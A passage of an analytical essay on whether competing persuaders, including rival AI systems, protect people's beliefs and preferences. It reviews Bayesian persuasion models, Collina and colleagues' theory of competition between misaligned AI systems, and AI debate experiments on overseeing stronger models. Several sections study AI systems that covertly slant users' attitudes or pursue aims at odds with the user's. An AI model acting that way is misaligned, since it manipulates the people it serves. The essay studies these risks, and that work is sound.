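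Hayek argued that even if each consumer heard from only one producer, the "much more powerful example of his fellows" would soon offset any harm. That argument depends on the consumer's fellows getting their tastes from somewhere else. Neighbours who use the same AI assistant as the consumer will tend to repeat the example it has already set. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) reports that hundreds of millions of people now use AI to draft and refine text, so some of what people learn about their neighbours' opinions also passes through AI. If their assistants have similar leanings, the example of others could reinforce the influence Hayek expected it to offset.

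Having two persuaders instead of one may not be enough to protect preferences. In one version of Kunievsky's model, two opposed elites take turns in power. Because the public's preferences persist over time, each elite has a reason to move opinion to a level that the other would find expensive to reverse. Neither elite controls opinion alone, but their choices still strongly influence what the public prefers.

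### What sceptics can still say

Most of the measured effects are small, short-lived or both. The clearest shifts appeared minutes after people used assistants that researchers had deliberately slanted. Covert persuasion barely moved attitudes when Kalla tested it over eight weeks of ordinary chatbot use.

People can also notice when they regret a choice. Someone who subscribes to a horror channel and finds that she doesn't enjoy it can cancel, and no persuader controls that experience completely. Regret should be a good check on manipulation for things like coffee, which people buy often and can judge for themselves. It works less well for a career or a vote, where people rarely see how the alternative would have turned out. It may also fail if the influence changed the standard by which people judge the result, so the woman who no longer wants to make up with her sister may feel no regret.

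Another reply is that much persuasion leaves preferences alone. Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, argues that the easiest way to persuade someone to do something is to find an action that really is in her interest and show her the evidence. Binder's example is Lyndon Johnson, who became the Democrats' leader in the US Senate when the post had almost no formal power. Johnson treated all 203 committee seats as possible trades, persuaded senators to swap seats, and got many of them onto committees they valued more, which gave them reason to keep him happy. Many of them disliked and distrusted him but took the deals because they benefited from them.

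An AI system could find such deals for far more people than Johnson could. If most AI persuasion works this way, vigilant people will often say yes, and they will be right to. Sceptics can reasonably count this as support for their view about preferences.

It does less to show that people stay in control. Binder points out that everyone may gain from their own deal and still wish that the AI system hadn't become so powerful. Suppose 1,000 people can each accept a deal worth 10 to them, and every acceptance gives the system a little more power, which leaves each of the 1,000 worse off by 0.02. Anyone who accepts gains 9.98 on balance, so each person should accept. If they all do, each gains 10 but loses 20. Nobody lied to them or changed what they wanted, so better vigilance would not have helped.

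Competing AI systems might offer people better terms. Binder doubts the competition would stay even, because a system that finds better deals can use the proceeds to find more.

### What nobody has measured

The largest gap in the evidence is how preferences change over years. The writing experiments measured only short-term effects, and Williams-Ceci and colleagues don't know whether the shifts last for weeks or build up with repeated use. Kalla's covert chatbot moved attitudes by 0.034 SD in eight weeks, but an experiment of that length can't show whether such shifts would accumulate or fade over years. If every eight weeks added the same amount and none of it faded, the total would be about 0.22 SD after a year and 1.1 SD after five. If most of each shift faded within weeks, attitudes would stay close to where they started.

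A longer study would need to measure what people want separately from how much they use the AI system, because they can use a product more without valuing it more. Researchers could ask participants what they want, observe what they choose when the system isn't involved, and check later whether they regret those choices.

Researchers could also apply the idea behind the study of migrants to people who change AI assistants only because they change employers. If their preferences continued to resemble those of people who still used the old assistant, that would suggest that the old assistant had a lasting effect, although the old workplace might also explain the resemblance. A randomized trial would be more convincing, but AI companies replace their models so often that a five-year trial would have to test a series of different systems.

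## When does competition between persuaders protect the listener in theory?

A vigilant listener can discount what an interested speaker tells her, but she can't make the speaker tell her more. A rival might get the speaker to say more, if the rival gains by revealing what the speaker left out. Economists use models of "Bayesian persuasion" to study when this happens. In these models, a persuader tries to influence what a rational listener does by choosing what evidence she sees.

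### How to steer a listener who reasons perfectly

Kamenica and Gentzkow introduced the model in *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011) with the example of a prosecutor and a judge. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 0.5. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He decides which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires him to report the results in full.

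If he investigates nothing, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always reveals the truth, she convicts 30%. He does better with an investigation that always incriminates the guilty and sometimes incriminates the innocent. Let q be the chance that an innocent defendant yields incriminating evidence. After seeing such evidence, the judge puts the probability of guilt at

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7q).

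This is at least 0.5 when 0.7q is at most 0.3, so the prosecutor sets q at 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, his evidence incriminates all 30 guilty ones and 30 of the 70 innocent ones, and the judge convicts all 60.

No other investigation would get him more convictions. Evidence that makes some defendants look guiltier must make others look less guilty, so the judge's beliefs have to average 0.3 across all defendants. If everyone she convicts is at least 50% likely to be guilty, she can convict at most 60% of defendants.

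This judge is as vigilant as a listener could be. She knows what the prosecutor wants and how he designed the investigation, and she discounts his evidence by exactly the right amount. But the evidence doesn't make her verdicts any more accurate. She gets 70 right, 30 convictions and 40 acquittals, and she would also have got 70 right by acquitting everybody. Her vigilance only ensures that the prosecutor can't leave her worse off than she would be without evidence.

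Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, study a similar problem with a single AI system. A user answers yes-or-no questions and wants to get as many right as possible. The AI system knows the answers but wants her to say yes as often as possible. They prove that if the system pursues its own aim optimally, at least half of the mistakes she would have made alone remain. Someone who could expect to get 14 out of 20 right by herself could get at most 17 with its help. If the answers are unrelated to one another, she gains nothing.

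### What a defence lawyer changes

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence lawyer who wants an acquittal and can also commission evidence. The judge sees everything both sides produce. In the only stable outcome, she now learns the truth about every defendant.

To see why, take the 60 defendants whom the prosecutor's evidence incriminates, half of them guilty. Suppose the defence lawyer commissions a test that proves one of the guilty defendants guilty and finds nothing on the other 59. Only 29 of those 59 are guilty, so the probability of guilt for each is about 0.49, and the judge convicts one defendant and acquits the rest.

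The prosecutor can reply with a test that clears one of the innocent. That leaves 58 defendants, 29 of them guilty, so the probability of guilt is back at 0.5 and the judge convicts them. Each reply gives the judge more information, which neither side can take back.

As long as the judge is unsure about any group of defendants, one side has a reply. If she is about to convict a group that includes innocent people, the defence lawyer can prove enough of the others guilty to push the probability of guilt for the rest below 0.5. If she is about to acquit a group that includes guilty people, the prosecutor can clear enough of the innocent to raise that probability to 0.5 for the rest. They run out of replies only when she knows who is guilty, and she then correctly convicts 30 people and acquits 70.

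In Wu's (2018) *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion*, the prosecutor goes first and the defence lawyer replies. The table shows what happens to 100 defendants if the prosecutor incriminates all 30 guilty ones and some number of innocent ones. It assumes the judge now acquits when the probability of guilt is exactly 0.5.

| Innocent people incriminated | Convictions if the lawyer stays silent | Convictions after the lawyer's best reply |
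|---|---|---|
| 29 | 59 | 1 |
| 10 | 40 | 20 |
| 0 | 30 | 30 |

For every innocent person the prosecutor incriminates, the defence lawyer can get one guilty person acquitted. The prosecutor therefore does best by revealing the whole truth at the start, which leaves the lawyer with nothing to add. A visitor who saw an honest prosecutor and an idle defence lawyer might wrongly conclude that the lawyer made no difference. A little-used AI system could likewise keep a popular one honest, provided users would hear from it whenever the popular one misled them.

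### When do more persuaders mean more information?

In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986), economists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts considered a related case in which persuaders already have the facts and can withhold them but can't lie. A sophisticated listener may then need only one persuader. For example, if a seller withholds information about a product, a sophisticated buyer assumes the worst, so a seller whose product is better than that has a reason to prove it. This works only if the buyer knows what the seller could have told her.

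A listener who takes everything at face value needs competition in which, whenever she is about to make a wrong decision, at least one persuader prefers the right decision and can prove that it is right. A courtroom meets this condition, because any wrong verdict hurts one of the lawyers. The result supports the sceptics' idea that rivals can protect people who aren't vigilant, but it doesn't cover mistakes from which every persuader gains.

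In general, competition can either raise or lower how much information persuaders reveal, according to *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2017). But the paper shows that if each persuader can add to what the others reveal in any way it likes, competing persuaders never reveal strictly less than they would if they colluded.

In their 2016 paper, Gentzkow and Kamenica show that under this condition information also tends to increase when more persuaders join or when their interests become more opposed. This is only a tendency because there can be more than one equilibrium. With two or more persuaders, full disclosure is always an equilibrium, even if they all dislike it, because once one persuader has revealed everything, the others gain nothing by holding back. But persuaders who would all prefer to reveal less may well settle on a different equilibrium. Full disclosure is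 the only equilibrium when their interests are directly opposed, as long as making the listener's beliefs more precise would change how well the persuaders do.

Competing persuaders can also reveal the wrong things. In what is essentially Gentzkow and Kamenica's example, two advisers are satisfied only if a client gets an important decision right and accepts a compromise on a trivial one. Getting the important decision right is worth 1 to the client. On the trivial one, the right choice is worth 0.01 and the compromise two thirds of that. A single adviser would explain the important decision fully and keep quiet about the trivial one, which would give the client a total of about 1.007.

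Two advisers might both reveal the answer to the trivial question. The client will then refuse to compromise whatever either adviser does, so neither gains anything by explaining the important decision. She therefore has to guess between two options and can expect only 0.51. Both advisers would like to avoid this outcome, but neither can alone.

In *On Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders*, Li and Norman (2018) construct examples in which adding a persuader reduces the information revealed to the listener. They show that this can happen if persuaders speak in turn instead of all at once, choose their strategies at random, or can't coordinate their evidence with one another's as closely as they like.

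A house sale illustrates the problem with speaking in turn. Suppose a buyer is ready to pay the full price. Her agent would earn more if she got a discount, but nothing if the sale fell through. The agent is considering a damp test, and would order it if no one else were involved. But suppose the seller's agent would respond to a bad result with a full survey, which would probably either restore the full price or end the sale. The buyer's agent may then do better by not ordering the test. The seller's agent has no reason to order a survey while the buyer is happy to pay the full price, so the buyer learns nothing about the house.

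The order of speaking matters here because the seller's agent can wait and respond. In *Sequential persuasion*, Li and Norman (2021) prove that adding a persuader who speaks first can't reduce the information the listener gets. They also find that persuaders who speak in turn never reveal more than those who speak at the same time.

Many competing persuaders can reveal only the quality of their own proposals, whereas two opposed lawyers can investigate the same facts. *Competitive information disclosure by multiple senders* (Au and Kawai, 2020) models such persuaders. Each one reveals more as the number of rivals grows, but they disclose everything only in the limit of infinitely many rivals. Two such rivals therefore protect the listener much less than two opposed lawyers do. Ordinary advertising probably resembles this model more than it does a trial.

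### Competition between misaligned AI systems

In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to AI. They ask whether someone who can use several AI systems, none of which exactly shares her interests, could do as well as she would with one that did.

Their game goes as follows:

1. Each AI provider commits to a rule for how its system will respond to anything the user might say. This corresponds roughly to training a model and releasing it.
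2. The user learns the rules and decides how to use the systems. She might put the same question to all of them, or show one system's answer to another and ask for criticism.
3. They talk. The systems know things that she doesn't, and she may know things that they don't.
4. She acts. Her payoff and the providers' payoffs depend on what she does and on the true state of the world.

The providers are in equilibrium when none of them could do better by changing its own rule while the others kept theirs.

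The main assumption is the convex hull condition, which requires that a weighted average of the providers' interests come close to the user's. Write u for the user's payoff and U₁ to Uₖ for the payoffs of the k providers, all on a scale from 0 to 1. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

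for every action a and every state of the world y. The convex hull is the set of all such weighted averages, and ε is the largest error that remains. No single provider has to be close to the user. If one overvalues an option by 0.4 and another undervalues it by 0.4, equal weights get it right. The user doesn't need to know the weights either, since the condition only requires that suitable ones exist.

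If the condition holds, competition ensures that in every equilibrium the user loses at most 2ε compared with what a perfectly aligned system would give her. If that system would give her 0.9 and ε is 0.05, she gets at least 0.8.

The proof uses the fact that, in equilibrium, no provider gains by switching to the rule a perfectly aligned system would use. Each provider's payoff is therefore at least as high as it would be if the user had perfect help, so the weighted average of their payoffs is also at least as high. That average matches the user's own payoff, up to a constant and an error of at most ε. She therefore does at least as well as she would with perfect help, less at most 2ε, because the error can enter on each side of the comparison.

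The argument holds only if the user gets the same result whichever provider makes the switch. Collina and colleagues prove three theorems that ensure this in different ways.

| How the user behaves | What else has to be true | Her guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| She can consult every system and uses them optimally | A perfectly aligned system could lead her to her best action | Within 2ε of perfect help |
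| She reports her beliefs honestly and usually, but not always, picks the better option | Learning what the systems know makes her own information less useful, and vice versa | Within 2ε of the best possible result, less some further losses |
| She tests every system, then uses only the best one | Nothing | Within 2ε of perfect help |

The further losses in the middle row come from conversations that end too early and from the user's occasional bad choices. The theorem in the last row is probably the most useful in practice. It fits a hospital that tries several medical AI systems and then signs a contract for one.

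The providers must also take account of each other. Collina and colleagues show this with another trial, in which two thirds of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer each act as if the judge will hear nobody else. The prosecutor provides no evidence, since the judge would convict everyone anyway. The defence lawyer designs evidence that identifies half of the guilty and leaves the rest indistinguishable from the innocent.

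Out of 90 defendants, the judge convicts 30, all of them guilty, and acquits 60, half of whom are guilty. She gets 60 verdicts right, as many as if she had convicted everyone without hearing any evidence. She therefore gains nothing from listening to the two lawyers, even though their interests average out exactly to hers. Rivals protect the listener by responding to each other, so it isn't enough that they disagree.

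Real AI systems might meet the condition if every company aims at the user's interests and errs at random, because the errors would average out as companies are added. With 10 possible actions and 10 possible states, Collina and colleagues' formula implies that 415 independent systems would be enough to bring ε down to 0.1 with 95% probability. Fewer might be enough, because the formula assumes the worst case. But there are far fewer than 415 independent developers of leading AI systems, and with an ε of 0.1 the user could still lose 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

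In one experiment, Collina and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate 1,000 moral scenarios using one prompt, to represent a user's values, and then using 100 rephrasings of it, to represent imperfect attempts to copy those values. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about 52% less squared error than the best single rephrasing. The reduction was more than 70% when they tried to match people's average film ratings. They also compared how nine language models and individual Americans answered opinion polls, and a combination of models again came closer to the individuals' answers than any single model did.

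These results provide weaker support than they appear to. A weighted combination can put all its weight on the best single model, so it has a built-in advantage over any single model. The theorems also depend on the largest error for any action and state, whereas the experiments measured average squared error. A combination could be close to someone's views on average and still be badly wrong on one issue where all the models err in the same direction.

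In a separate test, the researchers computed equilibria for small games in which a user picks one of up to six providers. The user's payoff never fell below the theoretical minimum and was usually higher. In most cases it rose significantly as soon as a second provider entered. But the calculations used idealized players and did not involve language models trying to persuade anyone.

### Which drug, and whether to prescribe one

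Collina and colleagues illustrate their condition with the example of a doctor who consults medical AI systems built or sponsored by drug companies. Each system favours good treatment, other things being equal, but also favours its own company's drug. Because each drug has only one manufacturer, they argue, the biases offset one another and the doctor's interests are the simple average of the systems' interests.

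The following numbers, made up for illustration, show when this works. Each of three companies adds 0.3 to the value of its own drug.

| Option | Value to the patient | Company A's payoff | Company B's payoff | Company C's payoff | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Drug B | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Drug C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
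| No drug | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |

If the doctor has to choose one of the drugs, the average is 0.1 too high for each of them. The constant c removes this error, so ε is zero and competition gives her the full benefit of a perfectly aligned system.

This no longer holds if the doctor can also prescribe nothing, because no company adds anything to the value of that option. The average now favours prescribing by 0.1, and it ranks drug A above no drug even though this patient would be better off without one. The best c splits that 0.1 evenly, which leaves an ε of 0.05, so the doctor could lose up to 0.1.

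A weaker guarantee doesn't prove that the companies would mislead her. Suppose each drug is the best of the three for a third of patients, and that in mild cases prescribing the best drug is worth 0.60 and prescribing nothing is worth 0.65. If doctors prescribe in mild cases, each company collects its 0.3 bonus on a third of them, so its average payoff is 0.60 + 0.3/3 = 0.70. If doctors learn that mild cases need no drug, each company's payoff is only 0.65, so no company has a reason to tell them.

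Each company does have a reason to speak up when a doctor gives a rival's drug to someone who would do better on the company's drug. It might also reveal that patients don't need its rivals' drugs, if it could do so without raising doubts about its own. But evidence that an illness clears up without treatment counts against all three drugs.

Each persuader's bias towards an option is the sum of a shared push, which is the average bias of all the persuaders, and an opposed push, which is the difference between that persuader's bias and the average. Company A's bias of 0.3 towards drug A consists of a shared push of 0.1 and an opposed push of 0.2, while companies B and C each have an opposed push of 0.1 against drug A. Opposed pushes always add up to zero, and rivalry can correct them. In this example, rivalry corrects which drug the doctor prescribes, but not whether she prescribes one.

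A shared push matters only if it is stronger towards some options than others, which is why it did no harm when the doctor had to choose a drug. Adding competitors can sometimes weaken the shared push. With ten companies and ten drugs, it would be only 0.03 towards each drug. But if every company gained 0.1 from any prescription, perhaps because patients who take one drug are more willing to take others, the shared push would stay at 0.1 or more no matter how many companies there were.

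Gentzkow and Kamenica find the same pattern in a model of advertising. A consumer can buy from one of two firms or from neither. Either both products are poor, both are good, or only the second firm's is good. In equilibrium she always learns whether only the second firm's product is good, because the firms have opposing interests in her believing it. But she may never learn whether both are good or both are poor, because both firms gain if she thinks both are good.

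But a small shared interest may not prevent full disclosure. In another of their examples, a court is trying a confessed terrorist, and the only doubt is whether the CIA obtained the confession legally or by torture. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer want different verdicts, but both want to keep terrorist groups uncertain about the CIA's methods. As long as each values winning the case more than complete secrecy, they still reveal everything.

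If secrecy is worth four times as much as winning, the evidence might only move the judge's belief that the confession was legal from 0.3 to either 0.25 or 0.75. She would then get 25% of verdicts wrong, compared with 30% if she heard no evidence. If secrecy is worth more than about six times as much as winning, neither lawyer wants to reveal anything.

### What the models assume about listeners and persuaders

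In all these models, the listener either hears every side or can compare the persuaders before choosing one. The defence lawyer protects the judge only because the judge listens to the defence. Someone who has only ever used one chatbot has neither protection, even if many rivals are on the market.

Gentzkow and Kamenica also assume that the listener can process unlimited information without effort, so no persuader can obscure another's message by adding useless ones. That is a strong assumption when the persuaders are AI systems, which can make dozens of claims in one conversation. The listener might have trouble finding a rival's one decisive fact among them.

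The listener also has to understand the persuaders well enough to draw the right conclusions. The judge knows how the prosecutor designed his investigation, and the user in the model by Collina and colleagues knows how each AI system will behave and how much weight to give its answers. Real users may understand far less, like the students who got no feedback and never learned to discount a bad AI adviser. A professional evaluator could do some of the assessment for them, which would fit the theorem about choosing a single system.

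The persuaders have to be very capable too, since the results describe what happens once each has found its best response to the others. Hossain, Wang and colleagues, in *Multi-Sender Persuasion*, prove that finding even one persuader's best response is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Real companies may never reach this equilibrium. They may also change their systems after users have evaluated them, whereas the model holds each company to its original rule. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a model without such commitments may become more relevant as AI systems change more over time.

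For the manipulation of preferences, the most important assumption is that the listener's preferences stay fixed. Every guarantee in this section measures her outcome by what she wants, and persuaders can change only her beliefs about how to get it. Suppose the medical AI systems gradually taught the doctor to value prescribing 0.1 more than she does now. Her interests would then exactly match the average of the companies' interests, ε would fall to zero, and the theorem would guarantee her the best possible result by her new standards. Changing her interests to match those of the AI systems can therefore satisfy the convex hull condition just as well as changing the systems to represent hers.

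## Do opposing campaigns cancel out in practice?

In experiments, people who hear equally strong arguments on both sides of an issue usually end up with about the same views as if they had heard neither. Outside experiments, opposing campaigns often have unequal resources, reach different people or run at different times, which makes them less likely to cancel out.

### Hearing both sides at once

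Political scientists use "frame" to mean the aspect of an issue that a message stresses. Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault asked people whether a hate group should be free to hold a political rally. When the question stressed free speech, 85% were in favour, compared with 45% when it stressed public safety. People who heard both frames tended to choose the side that fitted their existing principles. This supports the sceptics, because it suggests that opposing messages can let people rely on their own values.

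In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman also varied the strength of the frames and how often people saw them. One experiment concerned a proposal to manage urban growth. Some frames supported it with arguments such as preserving open space, and others opposed it with arguments such as economic costs. Chong and Druckman had already tested which frames people found convincing. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly offset each other. When people saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, the strong one had more influence, and repeating the weak one didn't make it more persuasive.

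That counts against the fear that whoever repeats a message most will win. It is less reassuring about AI systems, whose advantage over human debaters came from making many different claims in one conversation. A "strong" frame in these experiments is also just one that people find convincing, whether or not it is accurate.

Everyone in the two-sided groups saw both frames. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), John Zaller describes how people form opinions when their exposure to political messages is uneven. Whether a person receives a message depends on how closely she follows politics. She then accepts it unless she notices that it conflicts with her political loyalties, and noticing the conflict also takes some knowledge. When asked for her opinion, she answers from whichever accepted ideas come to mind.

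If nearly all the messages point the same way, attentive people of every political leaning move in that direction. If the messages are divided between left and right, attentive people accept their own side's messages and reject the other side's. Zaller's best-known example is the Vietnam War. While leading American politicians mostly supported the war, well-informed liberals and conservatives were both more likely to support it than people who paid little attention. After the politicians split, well-informed liberals turned against the war and well-informed conservatives kept supporting it.

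Competition between persuaders pushed the views of these informed liberals and conservatives apart, which an average across the two groups would partly hide. Researchers can look for this effect by comparing the groups or by checking whether opinions have become more spread out, but many studies report only the average.

An average can mislead even when there is only one persuader. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-5 argued against whichever side of an issue each person favoured, and people reported their views after every message. The researchers sorted 84 people into two groups according to how their views had changed. The 44 people in one group moved by an average of about 4 points out of 100, and the 40 in the other by about 44. The overall average of about 23 points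 describes neither group well. However, the sorting method can exaggerate such a split, because it produces distinct groups even when responses vary smoothly.

### Television advertising and unequal budgets

American election advertising is probably the best place to look for cancellation outside the laboratory, since two well-funded sides compete for the same voters. Its effects are hard to measure because campaigns advertise most where they expect ads to work. *Political Advertising and Election Results* (Spenkuch and Toniatti, 2018) avoids this problem by using American broadcasting rules that assign almost every county to a single television market.

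Campaigns buy advertisements for a whole market, usually centred on a large city. Counties along a given market border make up only about 5% of their markets' population, so campaigns have little reason to set their budgets with those counties in mind. Two similar, neighbouring rural counties in the same state can see very different numbers of political advertisements because they belong to different markets. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared such neighbours in the presidential elections of 2004, 2008 and 2012, using data on how many people saw each advertisement.

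The total amount of advertising had almost no effect on turnout, but the balance between the parties did affect the result. When the average person saw about 22 more advertisements for one candidate than for the other, the gap between the candidates' vote shares shifted by about half a percentage point. In a state with 5 million voters, that would change the margin by about 25,000 votes.

An advertising lead has a larger effect in less prominent races. The table covers elections from 2000 to 2018 and shows how much a candidate's share of the two-party vote rose when her side aired 100 more ads than her opponent's in the last two months of the campaign.

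| Office | Gain from 100 extra advertisements |
|---|---|
| President | About 0.02 points |
| Senate | 0.04 to 0.06 points |
| Governor | 0.06 to 0.09 points |
| House of Representatives | 0.08 to 0.09 points |
| State attorney general | 0.19 to 0.26 points |
| State treasurer | 0.34 to 0.35 points |

If both candidates for state treasurer air 1,000 advertisements, neither gains. If one airs 1,500 and the other 500, the first should gain about 3.5 points, even though the total number of advertisements is the same.

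In most types of race, the two parties' advertising is close to balanced on average because each side tends to match the other. This is one reason advertising rarely seems to decide elections. The balance depends on the campaigns' budgets rather than on anything voters do, and it fails when one side runs out of money. At roughly $200 per vote in a Senate race, a $2 million advantage would gain a candidate about 10,000 votes.

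Spenkuch and Toniatti also found signs that each additional advertisement has about as much effect as the last. If so, a richer campaign's advantage keeps growing with each advertisement it adds, and its rival has to match every one to cancel the effect. Two sides with access to the same technology also may not use it equally, as the Republican lead in AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms shows.

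Cancellation can't explain every small effect. In the field experiments that Kalla and Broockman reviewed, researchers randomly chose voters to receive extra contact from one campaign. The rival campaign didn't know who these voters were, so it couldn't have sent them extra messages in response. The average effect was zero, which suggests that voters were resistant, or had already heard so much from both sides that one more message made no difference.

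It is also unclear how much of advertising's effect comes from changed preferences. Spenkuch and Toniatti compared registered voters who lived close together but on opposite sides of a market border, and found that much of the effect could come from which party's supporters turned out. But turnout can't easily explain the pattern in the table, because someone who comes to vote for a senator can vote for a state treasurer on the same ballot. Persuasion explains it better, because advertisements probably change more minds where people have no settled opinion. In national surveys, between 20% and 40% of people could not rate the candidates for the House and Senate, whereas nearly everyone could rate the candidates for president.

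### The ban on cigarette commercials

Cigarette advertising provides an unusual test, because for a few years American television carried messages both for and against smoking. In 1967, regulators ruled that stations showing cigarette commercials also had to give time to the case against smoking, though not equal time. In 1970, the three main networks aired 1,560 anti-smoking messages, worth about a third as much as the cigarette commercials. Congress then banned cigarette commercials from radio and television from 2 January 1971. With no commercials left to balance, stations aired far fewer anti-smoking messages.

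Cigarette sales rose after the ban, according to EBSCO's *Cigarette advertising ban*. They should have fallen if the commercials had been the main thing keeping people smoking. Political scientist Gideon Doron pointed out that consumption had been declining before the ban, and argued that the ban was fully compatible with the tobacco industry's interests.

One explanation is that the commercials mostly moved smokers between brands. A company that stopped advertising on its own would have lost customers to its rivals, but if all stopped together, each could keep roughly the customers it had. *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) found that advertising had no significant effect on cigarette demand before or after the ban, though it did stimulate competition within the industry before 1971. *Cigarette Advertising and Public Policy* (Johnson, 1988) reviewed several other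 studies that also concluded that advertising bans did little to reduce demand.

The commercials may instead have encouraged smoking about as much as the anti-smoking messages discouraged it, even though the anti-smoking messages had less airtime. Removing both would then leave consumption roughly unchanged, and the campaigns would have cancelled out despite unequal budgets. Total sales don't show which explanation is right, because the ban stopped both kinds of message at once, the companies moved much of their spending to print, and prices and incomes also affect smoking.

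The case still shows the risk of measuring persuasion by total sales. If sales change only a little when all the messages stop, the messages may not have worked, or several may have offset one another.

### When AI systems argue against each other

AI researchers have studied opposed persuaders because they hope a debate between two AI systems can help a less knowledgeable judge find the truth. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan, John Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for different answers to a question about a story. The judge could not read the story, but the debaters could quote from it, and the judge could see which quotations were genuine. Without help, human judges chose the right answer 60% of the time and AI judges 48%. After watching a debate, human judges were right 88% of the time and AI judges 76%. Making the debaters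 more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further.

Later that year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debate on a wider range of questions in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Their AI judges did better after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer. But when the debaters had no information the judges lacked, the judges did not reliably do better with a debate than on their own. The large gains in the first experiment therefore probably came partly from the genuine quotations, which gave the judges facts they could rely on.

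In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues tested people who already had strong views. Participants judged factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change after talking either to one AI adviser or to two on opposite sides. Two advisers improved accuracy by 4% to 10%. People with mainstream views benefited most, but sceptical people also became somewhat more accurate.

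These results support the prediction of Gentzkow and Kamenica's courtroom model that rivals can leave a listener better informed, rather than back where she started. However, each question had a right answer, and one of the two debaters was arguing for it. A choice between lower taxes and better public services may have no right answer.

Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, studied what happens when the answer is disputed and one advocate is better than the other. They used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the real judges had disagreed. Four AI models of varying ability wrote arguments for both sides, and 20 versions of AI models acted as judges. Each advocate was equally likely to argue for either party, so it should have won about half the time if only the merits mattered.

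The stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 70% of the time on average, depending on the judge. When the most persuasive advocate faced the least persuasive, it won between 63% and over 90% of the time. Both sides had an advocate, but the side with the better AI system had a clear advantage. Giving the advocates the arguments that lawyers had made in the real cases narrowed the gap only slightly.

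Swapping the order of the two arguments also changed the verdict in 11% to 58% of trials. The 58% came from GPT-5-nano with minimal reasoning, which was easy to persuade. When Suttle and Lillis gave it an argument for one side only, it abandoned its original verdict 82% of the time. When it saw arguments for both sides, the most persuasive advocate beat the least persuasive only 63% of the time, so it appeared to be one of the judges least affected by skilful advocacy. The two arguments seem to have offset each other because the model could not tell which was better.

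By contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro with the larger reasoning budget changed its verdict only 7% of the time after a one-sided argument, and reversing the order changed only 11% of its decisions. It seems to have relied more on its own assessment of the case.

People may not respond as these models do. But a person who hears two fluent AI systems argue about a subject she knows nothing about could easily respond as GPT-5-nano did. Her opinion might not move towards either side on average, and a researcher might conclude that the two systems had cancelled out, even though her decision depended on which one she heard last.

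### Audiences who choose their side

Two campaigns can spend the same amount and still not offset each other if they reach different people. In *The Market for News* (2005), Sendhil Mullainathan and Andrei Shleifer use an economic model to explain why competition may divide audiences this way. Readers in the model value accurate news but dislike stories that contradict their beliefs, so newspapers can slant their stories to please them.

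If all readers hold the same belief, competing newspapers slant their stories towards it, just as a single newspaper would. Competition lowers the papers' prices but doesn't make them more accurate. If readers disagree, two newspapers each serve one side. They slant their stories further than their most partisan readers would like, because papers that resemble each other have to compete on price.

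Someone who reads both papers can still get close to the truth. Suppose the evidence gives a policy a 50% chance of working, and one paper's coverage suggests 70% while the other's suggests 30%. A reader who gives them equal weight arrives at 50%. If 90% of readers read only the paper they agree with, the market as a whole looks balanced, and the average reader's estimate may be exactly right, but those 90% are each wrong by 20 points.

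Broockman and Kalla tested what happens when people hear the side they normally avoid. In September 2020, they offered regular viewers of the conservative channel Fox News $15 an hour to watch its more liberal competitor CNN for up to seven hours a week. The viewers learned about topics that Fox had covered little, and their views on some issues became more moderate. After the payments stopped, most went back to Fox, and the effects largely faded.

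So partisan viewers do respond to the other side when they hear it, but these viewers had not chosen to watch CNN, even though it was available to them. People who pick a chatbot because it tends to agree with them could likewise never use a rival chatbot with better arguments, so the rival would not protect them. AI companies have a reason to supply agreeable chatbots, since there is evidence that users prefer them.

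### Persuaders who take turns

Opposing messages offset each other best when people hear them together. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), Chong and Druckman separated competing messages by days or weeks. Most people then gave more weight to the latest message because the effect of the earlier one had faded, but people who had thought carefully about the first message tended to keep the view they had formed.

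The effects of political advertising can fade quickly. In an experiment by Alan Gerber and colleagues, which Spenkuch and Toniatti describe, a campaign for governor of Texas aired advertisements in 18 television markets at randomly chosen times. The advertisements had a sizeable effect on people's attitudes, but that effect almost disappeared within one or two weeks.

Suppose two opposing campaigns spend the same amount, each can move voters by 10 points, and half of the remaining effect disappears every week. If one campaign advertises four weeks before the election and the other on the day before, the first has about 0.6 points of its effect left on election day and the second about 9. The net effect is a shift of more than 8 points toward the second campaign.

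When preferences persist, the advantage can go to whoever acts first. In Kunievsky's model of two elites who take turns in power, public opinion stays where one elite leaves it until the other spends resources to shift it. Circumstances in each period determine which of two policies each elite wants, and the elites always want opposite ones. The elite in power needs the support of half the public to enact its choice.

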